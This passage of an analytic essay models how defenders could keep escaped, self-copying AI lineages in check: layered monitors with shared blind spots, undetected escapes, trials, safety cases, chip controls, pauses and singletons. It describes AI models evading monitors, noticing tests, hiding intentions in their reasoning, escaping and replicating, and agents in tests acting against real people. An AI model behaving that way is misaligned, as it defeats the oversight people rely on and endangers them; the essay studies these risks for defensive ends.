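| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Once common causes account for a few per cent of misses, a third layer adds almost no protection. To get the overall miss rate down to 1 in 100,000 with layers this good, defenders have to keep that share to about 1%, however many layers they add.

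On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash near Java and all four engines stopped, although the crew restarted them and landed. Four engines are very unlikely to fail together by coincidence, but these were all taking in the same ash. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that the way regulators reason about redundancy makes them predict imperfectly how much it helps in practice.

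Software is worse in this respect because its failures come from design mistakes, and separate designers make similar ones. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programmers share nothing, because some inputs are harder than others.

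The same effect applies to escapes. Suppose 1% of escaping AIs are very stealthy, and each of two layers misses 10% of these but catches all the others. Each layer then misses 1 escape in 1,000 overall. Even if the layers' mistakes on stealthy AIs are independent, together they miss 1 escape in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 that multiplying their overall miss rates would give.

AI enforcers are also likely to share causes of failure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI to monitor another as typical. If developers trained both on similar data by similar methods, the monitor may be persuaded by the same arguments and miss the same tricks. If both are copies of one model, a hidden goal in one is probably in the other too. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack showed a mild version of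 this problem when they adopted the agents' point of view.

Weaknesses that several defences share matter more when the attacker is intelligent. A flaw that accounted for 5% of accidental misses could account for nearly all deliberate evasions, because an AI that discovered it would use it every time. Defenders can reduce these shared weaknesses by combining AI monitors with simpler barriers that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as physical limits on network connections.

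### Escapes that nobody notices

The calculations so far assume that defenders know when they have missed something. But a lineage that got past them might lie dormant or spread unnoticed for years. Even with the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found out only from the victim.

Let d be the chance that defenders eventually notice a lineage they failed to stop. An escape becomes a known miss with probability q × d. After n escapes with no known miss, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on q × d, and so 3/(n × d) on q. If defenders notice half of their misses, they need 600,000 escapes without a known miss to support a miss rate of at most 1 in 100,000. If they notice a tenth, they need 3 million. If they notice none, they will record no misses whatever the true miss rate is.

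For the same reason, finding no rogue lineage is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a rogue lineage is already running somewhere, and that a search would find it 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls to about 17%. If the search would have found it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

The value of d is probably lowest where it matters most, because an AI that can deceive the monitors guarding a data centre may also deceive the ones that search for it afterwards. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. AISI's December 2026 tests also indicate that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

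Defenders can estimate d by planting harmless test programs and counting how many the searchers find. They can also compare two separate searches. Suppose each team finds 20 rogue copies, and ten of them are found by both. Each team has found half of the other's finds, which suggests that each finds about half of all copies. There would then be about 40 copies, of which ten remain hidden. If both teams rely on similar AI models, their finds will overlap more and the estimate of hidden copies will be too low.

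### How much trials and near misses can add

Defenders could run *challenge trials*, in which they instruct a test AI to break out of a closed copy of the real environment and see whether the defence stops it. At 1,000 trials a day, they could run 300,000 in ten months instead of waiting 3,000 years for that many real escapes. Butler and Finelli's figures show why this works for rare events. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but one that receives one input a month would need only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second.

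It is then hard to know whether the trials resemble real escapes. If 1% of real escapes use methods that the trials leave out, and the defence misses half of those, its true miss rate is at least 1 in 200, no matter how many trials it passes. A later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test itself then limited confidence in the results. An AI model may also notice that it is in a trial and behave differently.

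Outside testers can find methods the defenders overlooked. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Any weakness they find would show definitively that the defence has a gap, but finding none would support the defence only against attackers about as capable as the testers.

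Near misses also provide evidence about reliability without requiring a disaster. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations after agents in its tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of the paused evaluations.

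Counting near misses can greatly reduce the number of trials defenders need. Suppose a defence has two layers. To show directly that both miss the same escape no more than once in a million, defenders need 3 million trials in which the layers never both miss. If defenders could assume that the layers were independent, they would need only about 3,000, enough to put each layer's miss rate below 1 in 1,000. The saving depends entirely on that assumption. To rule out the case in which 5% of misses have a common cause, they would need about 60,000 trials in which at least one layer always worked. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can show that independence is false, but can't show that it holds at such low failure rates. Near misses are therefore more useful for showing that a defence is unreliable than for certifying it.

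### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. For rogue AI, a safety case might argue that a model can't access its own weights, that monitors would catch it if it tried, and that the two safeguards don't share a weakness. Each claim needs its own support, so that critics can see which one to challenge.

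Feakins and colleagues think most safety cases for AI fall short of this tradition. The usual argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the argument. A case written after the system is built can become "paper safety", a justification for a decision that managers have already made. Feakins and colleagues also discuss a criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

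OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines include some protection against paper safety. A different staff member must write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the argument, and each senior leader who reviews it can veto the training run, according to 卜 in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

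The value of a safety case depends on how likely it is to be wrong, and in what way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers think the argument is 80% likely to be sound. If it is sound, the defence misses 1 escape in a million, and if it is unsound, 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 escapes over a century and every miss fatal, the chance of survival is about 79%. Now suppose the defence stops every escape in 3,000 realistic trials. If the argument were unsound, this would happen only 5% of the time, so the chance that the argument is sound rises to about 99% and the chance of survival to 98%. Without a good argument, it would take hundreds of thousands of trials to justify similar confidence.

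Passing the trials raises the chance of survival much less if the hidden flaw is rarer. An unsound defence that misses 1 escape in 10,000 will probably pass 3,000 trials too, so the chance rises only from 87% to 89%. The 80% is also a judgement that needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining different kinds of evidence justifies somewhat stronger claims, but still far weaker ones than required.

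Their later article gives more weight to confidence and to the chance that a program has no dangerous faults at all. An 80% chance of a perfect defence would mean at least an 80% chance of survival over any period. Engineers might justify that level of confidence for a small program that isolates a model from the network, especially if they can prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. The proof's value would still depend on whether the specification matched the real machine and the people running it. Nobody yet has a specification complete enough for such a proof about a monitor that is itself a large AI model.

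Defenders could also avoid needing such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which forced designers to add separate safety mechanisms. If defenders against rogue AI accepted the same limit, they would have to cut escapes from 100 a year to 10, or ensure that no more than about one miss in ten was fatal, to have a 90% chance of lasting a century. They would then need 30,000 clean trials to support the miss rate instead of 300,000.

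## What could push the risk per year toward zero, and what pushes it back up?

Defenders can survive indefinitely only if the yearly risks have a finite sum, so a one-time cut in risk, however large, only postpones failure. Better alignment, control of computer chips, mathematical proof and better detection could each keep the risk falling for a long time. To keep it falling forever, they would have to keep improving faster than AI spreads, while other forces push the risk back up.

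### Escapes per agent

The number of escapes in a year is the number of AI agents multiplied by the average chance that an agent escapes. If the number of agents rises tenfold every year, the chance per agent must fall by more than tenfold every year for the number of escapes to decline. The table starts with 100 escapes in the first year.

| Yearly fall in the chance per agent | Escapes in year 2 | Escapes in year 6 | Escapes over all time |
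|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 200 | 3,200 | no limit |
| Tenfold | 100 | 100 | no limit |
| Twelvefold | 83 | 40 | 600 |
| Twentyfold | 50 | 3 | 200 |

If the number of agents grew tenfold a year, escapes would still rise by 11% a year even if each agent's chance of escaping fell ninefold every year. The improvement required depends on how fast the number of agents grows. Gan reports that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is fourfold a year. If the number of agents grew at that pace, the chance per agent would have to fall more than fourfold a year for escapes to decline.

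The number of agents must stop growing eventually, because agents need chips and electricity. After growing tenfold each year for five years, it would be 100,000 times as large as at the start. If it then stayed constant, the chance per agent would only have to fall slightly faster than 1/t.

Defenders can also spread the improvement across several safeguards. If the chance of escape, the chance of a miss (q) and the share of misses that are fatal (s) each fell by a factor of 2.2 a year, the risk per agent would fall by a factor of about 10.6.

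OpenAI published layered safeguards on 18 November 2026 to try to reduce the chance that a model escapes. The company now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

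That is fast compared with the 54 minutes per copy in Palisade's quickest replication test, but someone first has to give the order. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that, under rules from August, OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a concern, and they must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Those two steps can take an hour, which is long enough for about one copy at Palisade's rate. A halt order also doesn't stop a copy already running on someone else's computers.

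Growth would soon cancel the benefit of any single improvement. If the new safeguards cut the chance of escape a hundredfold, two years of tenfold annual growth would offset the reduction. Keeping agents off the internet is also impractical after release, because many customers want agents that can use it.

Better alignment could do more, because if a model has no tendency to escape under any circumstances, running more copies of it adds no risk. The danger then comes from new generations of models. If developers release two generations a year and each has a 1% chance of being misaligned, the chance of a misaligned generation is about 2% a year, however many copies they run. To satisfy the finite-sum condition, developers would have to stop building new generations or keep making each one more reliably aligned than the last.

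### Control of the chips

An escaped AI can't copy itself without suitable hardware. Outsiders can detect and monitor the use of large amounts of computing power, according to research by Sastry and colleagues and by Shavit that Gan cites. Governments could also require manufacturers to make chips that run only approved software.

In principle, this could make the risk per year keep falling toward zero. If every new chip were controlled from some date on, and a fifth of the remaining uncontrolled chips wore out each year, about 11% of them would be left after ten years and one in 70,000 after 50. If the risk per year were proportional to the number of uncontrolled chips, the total risk over the whole future would equal that of five years at the initial level.

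More efficient software would push the risk back up. If the computing power that a dangerous model needs halved every year, the remaining uncontrolled chips could run 60% more copies each year even as they wore out. This growth would end when efficiency reached its physical limits, but the risk per year might be very high by then.

Illegal production would be a more permanent problem. If a secret factory made uncontrolled chips equal to 1% of the original stock each year, the stock would settle at 5% of its original size, and the hazard would stop falling. The controls would also have to last as long as anyone kept a copy of the AI's weights, because someone who found a chip to run an old copy could start a new lineage.

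### What proof can remove

Fixing software removes flaws one at a time, and each fix may add another. With a machine-checked proof, engineers write down exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument that the code always does it. The proof remains just as strong as attackers become more capable, so it is one of the few defences that could reduce some part of the risk to zero.

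But developers keep writing new software. Suppose critical systems contain 1,000 exploitable flaws, proofs eliminate half of the remaining flaws each year, and new code adds 100. The number of flaws settles at 200, and the hazard never falls below what those 200 create. If developers prove most new code correct before using it and add only 10 flaws a year, the number settles at 20. To reach zero, they would have to stop adding flaws altogether.

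Proofs also rest on assumptions, which can fail. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of confirming that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed it to resist future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

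In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced a much faster attack on HAWK. One researcher, not an expert in this kind of cryptography, worked with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of finding how one lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, maps onto another. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that shortens the search. For HAWK-256, a small key size, the expected work of recovering the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that would cut the time from 585 years to less than five minutes.

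Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to break, but restoring the intended security would require doubling the key size, which removes much of the scheme's appeal. The French report *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* describes the withdrawal of HAWK from the competition by its designers.

A proof that a program implemented HAWK correctly would not have prevented this attack. Anthropic distinguishes errors in how programmers write cryptographic code, which its model had found before, from flaws in the underlying mathematics. Proof can eliminate the coding errors, but nobody has proved that the mathematical problem behind any practical signature scheme is hard. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a major open question in computer science.

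The attack did no harm, because HAWK was not in use and the review was meant to find such weaknesses in time. But it should worry defenders against rogue AI that two years without a successful attack showed only that HAWK could resist the people and tools of those years, not the more capable attacker that came next. Four months later, unreleased Claude models slightly weakened the mathematics behind two encryption standards, with no risk to data today, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026).

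A safety margin helps against attacks that nobody has discovered yet. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in ten rounds. Anthropic's model also made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the full ten-round cipher remains secure.

### Detection that keeps up with growth

Better detection lowers q. Suppose each monitor misses one escape in ten, and the monitors' mistakes are independent. If the number of agents rises tenfold a year and nothing else improves, defenders must add slightly more than one monitor a year on average to push the risk per year toward zero.

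Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses an estimated 20% as much computing power as the agents it monitors. If each additional monitor used as much, the monitors together would use more than twice as much as the agents after ten years.

Defenders might be able to manage that, but extra monitors stop helping once most misses come from a shared blind spot. One possible blind spot is a model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

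### Why the risk can rise again

Removing rogue AIs leaves behind the ones that hide best. Cadotte compares this to antibiotics, which clear susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to cause later infections, and to chemotherapy, which can shrink a tumour while drug-tolerant cells survive.

Suppose each sweep removes 90% of ordinary rogue copies but only 10% of stealthy ones, which make up 1% of the population at first. All copies multiply equally fast between sweeps. The first sweep removes 89% of the population, the second 83%, the third 54% and the fourth 20%. The share removed falls because 88% of the copies are stealthy by the fourth sweep, even though no copy has changed and the defenders' tools work as well as before.

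Selection can affect authorised agents too. Cadotte shows that a population's average rate of unauthorised copying can rise above a certified limit even if each agent's own rate stays fixed. Suppose 1% of a company's agents have a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping and the rest have a 1 in a million chance. If the riskier agents finish more tasks, the company might copy them 20% more often. After 25 generations they would make up about half of all agents, and the average chance of escape would be about 25 times higher, whereas the growth condition requires that average to fall.

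New technology can also undo earlier progress. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says its model Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a brief window in which AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage".

Suppose the hazard halves every year, but a new technology returns it to its starting level every five years. Each five-year cycle then adds about twice the first year's hazard to the cumulative total. That total grows without limit, so the defenders are certain to fail eventually, even though the hazard falls in most years.

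A long quiet period may itself be dangerous, because voters and managers see the cost of policing but not the disasters it prevents. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and grows by a tenth each year as budgets shrink, the chance of surviving 50 years is 31%, compared with 95% if the risk stays at 0.1%. If budgets were restored after a near miss every ten years, returning the risk to 0.1%, the chance would be 92%.

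Thorstad adds in *High risk, low reward* that safety is a global public good. Each country gets only part of the benefit and would rather others paid, and short election cycles discourage spending on distant dangers.

There is also evidence that spending on safety rises in the long run. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) cites economic models in which richer societies give up some growth for a better chance of survival. In practice, health has taken a growing share of research and of total spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But these trends cover dangers that people see regularly, and people might not see rogue AI regularly if defenders police it well.

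Settlement beyond Earth would give rogue lineages more places to hide. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could halt a model there within 35 seconds. Thorstad discusses Tarsney's scenario in which people spread to habitable planets in every direction at a fixed speed, so the settled region grows with the cube of time. If a lineage from any settlement could destroy all the others, the yearly risk per settlement would have to fall faster than 1/t⁴.

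Distance could also protect people. Ćirković has pointed out that if nothing travels faster than light, settlements many light-years apart might have years to prepare for a catastrophe that began elsewhere. Losing one settlement would then not doom humanity. Thorstad replies that this protection is many millennia away, and that a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth.

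### Is humanity in a "time of perils"?

Some writers, including Ord, expect the risk to fall steeply once humanity learns to manage its new powers. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period before then the "time of perils". Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the same pattern held for rogue AI, defenders would face a few very dangerous generations followed by a long, much safer period.

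Thorstad examines how far and how fast the risk would have to fall. The argument is about the value of preventing extinction. It starts with a model in which every century humanity survives is worth v and the risk of extinction per century is always r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if r is 20% and 999v if r is 0.1%.

In this model, cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v, whatever r is. A higher risk makes the cut more likely to save humanity, but it also shortens the future humanity can expect.

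Thorstad then assumes a risk of 20% per century during the perils and a much lower risk afterwards. The last three columns of the table give the value, in multiples of v, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Length of the perils | Chance of getting through them | If later risk is 1% per century | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
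| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk is extremely valuable only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is tiny. To reach the highest value in the table, the risk must fall by a factor of 2,000 after two centuries. Humanity would still not survive forever, because the later risk stays constant at 0.01% per century. At that rate, humanity would last about a million years on average.

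Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a drop are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they give few details of how this would happen or how much it would help. Greater unity, for example, would make governments take more account of people outside their borders. A country with 5% of the world's population would then consider at most 20 times as many people, which is far short of 2,000 times.

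Thorstad thinks economic growth is a better argument. Aschenbrenner's model, an earlier version of the work with Trammell, predicts that risk first rises and then falls as people become rich enough to spend heavily on safety. But risk in that model comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards Earth. The result also requires societies to divide their resources optimally, which they may not do.

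Settling other planets would mainly protect against natural disasters. Ord puts the risk from these at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, less than a thousandth of the total.

Thorstad leaves aside a possibility that is important for the question of rogue AI, namely that AI will end the perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every risk.

Defenders of the hypothesis can also reply that the alternatives are no less surprising. A risk of 20% per century can't have been normal in the past, because humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries and would have had about a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving even 100 of them. Anyone who accepts the 20% figure must therefore believe the risk rose a great deal recently, and it is not obvious why it should stay high forever instead of falling again.

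The possibility that the risk will drop can also affect the decisions of someone who isn't confident that it will. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to the most favourable case in the table and 90% to a permanent risk of 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v, which is 160 times what it would be worth if the risk never fell. This is a good reason to work on prevention, but it doesn't justify optimism, since that person should still put the chance of getting through the perils at only about 6%.

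Forecasts about engineered pandemics provide some evidence of a drop in yearly risk. Clancy reports a tournament in which experts' median estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. These estimates imply a yearly risk of about 0.36% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.05% between 2050 and 2100, a sevenfold fall.

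Superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, gave 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%, which implies that annual risk falls only from about 0.06% to 0.05%. Even the experts' sevenfold fall is much too small to produce the high values in Thorstad's table.

### What a pause does

If the present is a dangerous period, people could try to get through it quickly or slow down and prepare. Clancy notes that faster growth could be safer in Aschenbrenner's model, because society would sooner be rich enough to pay for safety. For AI, the safer choice depends on whether danger builds up with time or with progress.

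Gan distinguishes *state hazard*, the danger that builds up with each month a model runs, from *step hazard*, the danger of moving to a stronger model. One reason to expect step hazard, according to OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases, is that new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

Gan combines the two. Let F be the capability of the best model, h(F) its state hazard per month, k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability, and S the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard rate is

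[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

If developers progress half as fast and learn nothing useful from the extra time, the total state hazard doubles and the total step hazard stays the same. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. If safety research achieved nothing, limits on research computing that stretched Gan's 18-month climb to 30 months would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%.

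A pause can greatly reduce the risk if the safety research done during it works. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a figure fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. Under this assumption, a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

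A pause reduces risk more if it comes early, because a more capable model is more dangerous to keep running. Each extra month of pause reduces the cumulative hazard by about m × A − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the current model. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. From month 15.9 it is negative, so another month of pause increases the hazard, because the current model is already dangerous and little later danger is left to prevent.

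In the same model, an indefinite pause would meet the finite-sum condition if research kept adding m every month forever. The total hazard of the pause would then be w/m. For a pause at the start of the climb, this is about 0.027, which gives a 2.7% chance of catastrophe over all future time. For a pause at the end, when the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, the total is about 7, which leaves only a 0.1% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If research ever stopped producing new protection, the remaining state hazard would be constant and catastrophe would be certain in either case.

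Developers may also have more chips when a pause ends and so progress faster. In Gan's model this reduces the risk, because they spend less time at each dangerous level. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from the pause, but a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises that chance. The benefit could disappear if rapid progress makes each step more dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ends.

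A pause would stop developers from creating stronger models that might also escape, but it would not remove lineages that had already escaped. Gan's calculations also assume a developer that follows the rules and a rival that needs about a year to catch up. A longer pause would require the rival to stop too.

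## Does permanent policing require a singleton?

Permanent policing needs an arrangement that reaches every place where a rogue AI could run, lasts as long as the threat does, and can stop its strongest members from breaking the rules. Bostrom's definition of "singleton" is broad enough to cover almost any such arrangement, which would not have to be a world government or a dominant AI. A strong enough defence might make that much control unnecessary.

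### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Some of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. If every advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, those cultures and their values would together count as an "agency". A moral code could also qualify if it required its followers to favour one another and they could monitor and enforce compliance, because outsiders would then gain by joining. By the same reasoning, a treaty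 would be a singleton if it bound every power and none could profitably leave.

A singleton's inhabitants could pursue very different goals, as people do in a liberal democracy, and a superintelligent singleton might do little more than guarantee security in the background. According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what suits it best and everyone ends up worse off.

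The alternative is a *multipolar order*, in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule all the others. The world is multipolar today. Even a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. This forecast could be right even if policing rogue AI doesn't require a singleton.

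### Why one gap could be enough

A rogue lineage can settle wherever enforcement is weakest. Suppose each rogue copy leaves 0.5 successors on average in well-policed countries and 1.5 in a haven that does nothing about them. If the haven has 10% of the world's suitable computers and copies land at random, the overall average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.6, and every lineage dies out. But if more than half of all new copies go to the haven, the average is above 1. The AI doesn't have to plan this, because copies that tend to choose the haven leave more successors.

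A government might create a haven on purpose. It could refuse inspections, protect an escaped AI it found useful, or build dangerous systems because it feared a rival would build them first. Bostrom lists arms races among the problems that may be unsolvable while many independent agencies hold power at the top level.

As with individual escapes, one country can account for nearly all the risk. If 194 countries each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a lineage that causes final failure, and one more country has a 1% chance, that country accounts for 98% of the combined risk.

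Coverage also has to be continuous. If a country stopped policing for a year and its rogue population doubled every month, that population would grow about 4,000-fold.

These examples show that defenders need global coverage, but not that one agency has to provide it. Other countries could help the haven do its own policing, pay it to do so, or cut its network connections. Disconnecting it would trap most copies inside, though they could still multiply until they ran out of hardware there.

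### The cost of restraint among rivals

Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. His main examples are uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers. Uploads that gave up play, friendship and perhaps even consciousness to work more efficiently might multiply faster than those that kept them.

Society could try to stop such minds from arising, or use laws and taxes to remove their advantage. Bostrom thinks prevention alone would fail. Computers can copy a mind perfectly, but learning, growth and new combinations of parts would still produce unexpected variants. A rogue AI that retrains itself would produce them too.

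Changing the laws would work only if every power did it. A single power could restrain the dangerous kinds at home, but if this made it less productive, rivals without such rules would outgrow it. Selection would then continue between powers instead of within them. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it could accept the lost productivity indefinitely.

Suppose two powers start with equal economies. One neglects policing and grows by 5% a year, while the other pays for strict policing and grows by 4%. After a century, the stricter power has 28% of their combined economy, and after 500 years it has less than 1%. By then, most of the world's computers would probably belong to the power that neglects policing.

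However, Bostrom's argument applies only to restraint that makes a power less productive overall. Policing rogue AI also protects the country that pays for it, since rogue copies steal computing resources and may sabotage their hosts. Competition should therefore favour some policing, but probably not enough, because each country has little reason to remove lineages that mainly threaten others.

Suppose strict policing costs a country $10 billion a year and prevents $30 billion of damage, of which $6 billion would have fallen on that country. If it pays the whole cost itself, it loses $4 billion a year, even though the world gains $20 billion. Other countries could make policing worthwhile for it by contributing slightly more than $4 billion a year. They would need to agree on who pays, but that would not require a common ruler.

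### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom later made a more general case for global control, based on his vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that at some level of technology, civilisation is almost certain to be destroyed unless the world becomes much better at preventing dangerous acts. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his thought experiment about a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have to ban glass, metal or electricity, and cities might be destroyed before they could try.

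Bostrom identifies two weaknesses in the present order. States have only a limited ability to do what he calls preventive policing, which means stopping individuals before they act. The world also has only a limited ability to make states cooperate when they have strong reasons not to, which is a failure of global governance.

Some technologies can be controlled only if every country polices them and can detect even small groups using them. Excellent policing in most countries would not be enough if one country refused to do it and a single release could kill billions. Even a treaty that every state obeyed would fail if states couldn't detect a small group at work. Self-copying AI could be one of these technologies, since a hobbyist with an open-weight model might release a lineage by accident and a government might shelter one deliberately.

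Bostrom also doubts that the world can wait until the danger is obvious. Decades of effort have not eliminated nuclear weapons, even though everyone agreed they were dangerous. Countries need time to negotiate an agreement and build the means to enforce it, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. A fast-growing rogue AI population would leave much less time.

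This case for global control is weaker than it looks. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and does not judge whether the benefits of control would outweigh its dangers. The global authority he describes would need to settle only the few disputes that civilisation depends on, and could leave states free to disagree about everything else.

His most extreme example of preventive policing is also a poor model for AI. In it, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would check for signs of an attack. That might be necessary if people could build weapons from household objects, but a capable AI needs suitable chips and electricity. Defenders might be able to monitor large data centres without monitoring every person, at least until dangerous models could run on ordinary computers.

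### Could many powers with advanced AI coexist?

Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, considers a world in which several groups own AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can). These AIs follow their owners' orders, so they are not rogue. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders in this way because their builders will want to keep control.

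The first owner of an AGI could try a *pivotal act*, an action that prevents anyone else from building a rival. If AI progresses fairly slowly, Herd expects such an act to be dangerous, because the first AGI would have to rely on methods like sabotaging other projects, which might fail or start a nuclear war. If nobody attempts it, more and more groups will acquire AGIs that can improve themselves. Eventually an owner may order their AGI to hide, build up strength and attack.

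Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Players who meet repeatedly can keep cooperating by threatening to punish betrayal next time, but that threat fails if the first betrayal wins outright.

A simple calculation shows when the threat of retaliation is enough. Let w be the chance that a surprise attack succeeds. Compared with continued peace, let G be what the attacker gains from success and L what it loses from failure. Attacking pays on average only if w × G is greater than (1 − w) × L, which means that

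w > L/(G + L)

If an owner would lose nine times as much from a failed attack as it would gain from a successful one, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 90%. If the loss and gain would be equal, the threshold is 50%. As AGI spreads, the chance grows that at least one owner will accept poor odds.

Herd concludes that people could survive for a while if a few governments each controlled a superhuman AI, but "not indefinitely" unless the AIs devised a way of cooperating that no human has thought of. Herd notes that people have so far survived the nuclear standoff, which has a similar structure, though with only nine nuclear-armed states.

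A commenter replied that the argument contradicts itself. If the first attacker wins, its attack was a successful pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be too difficult. If they are too difficult, an attacker might win the first fight but could not stop new rivals from building AGI and displacing it.

Herd accepted that the two acts require the same abilities, but replied that a feasible act can still kill many people. Decent owners would hesitate to risk mass destruction and might wait too long. A ruthless owner would not hesitate, so the worst owner might act first and control the future.

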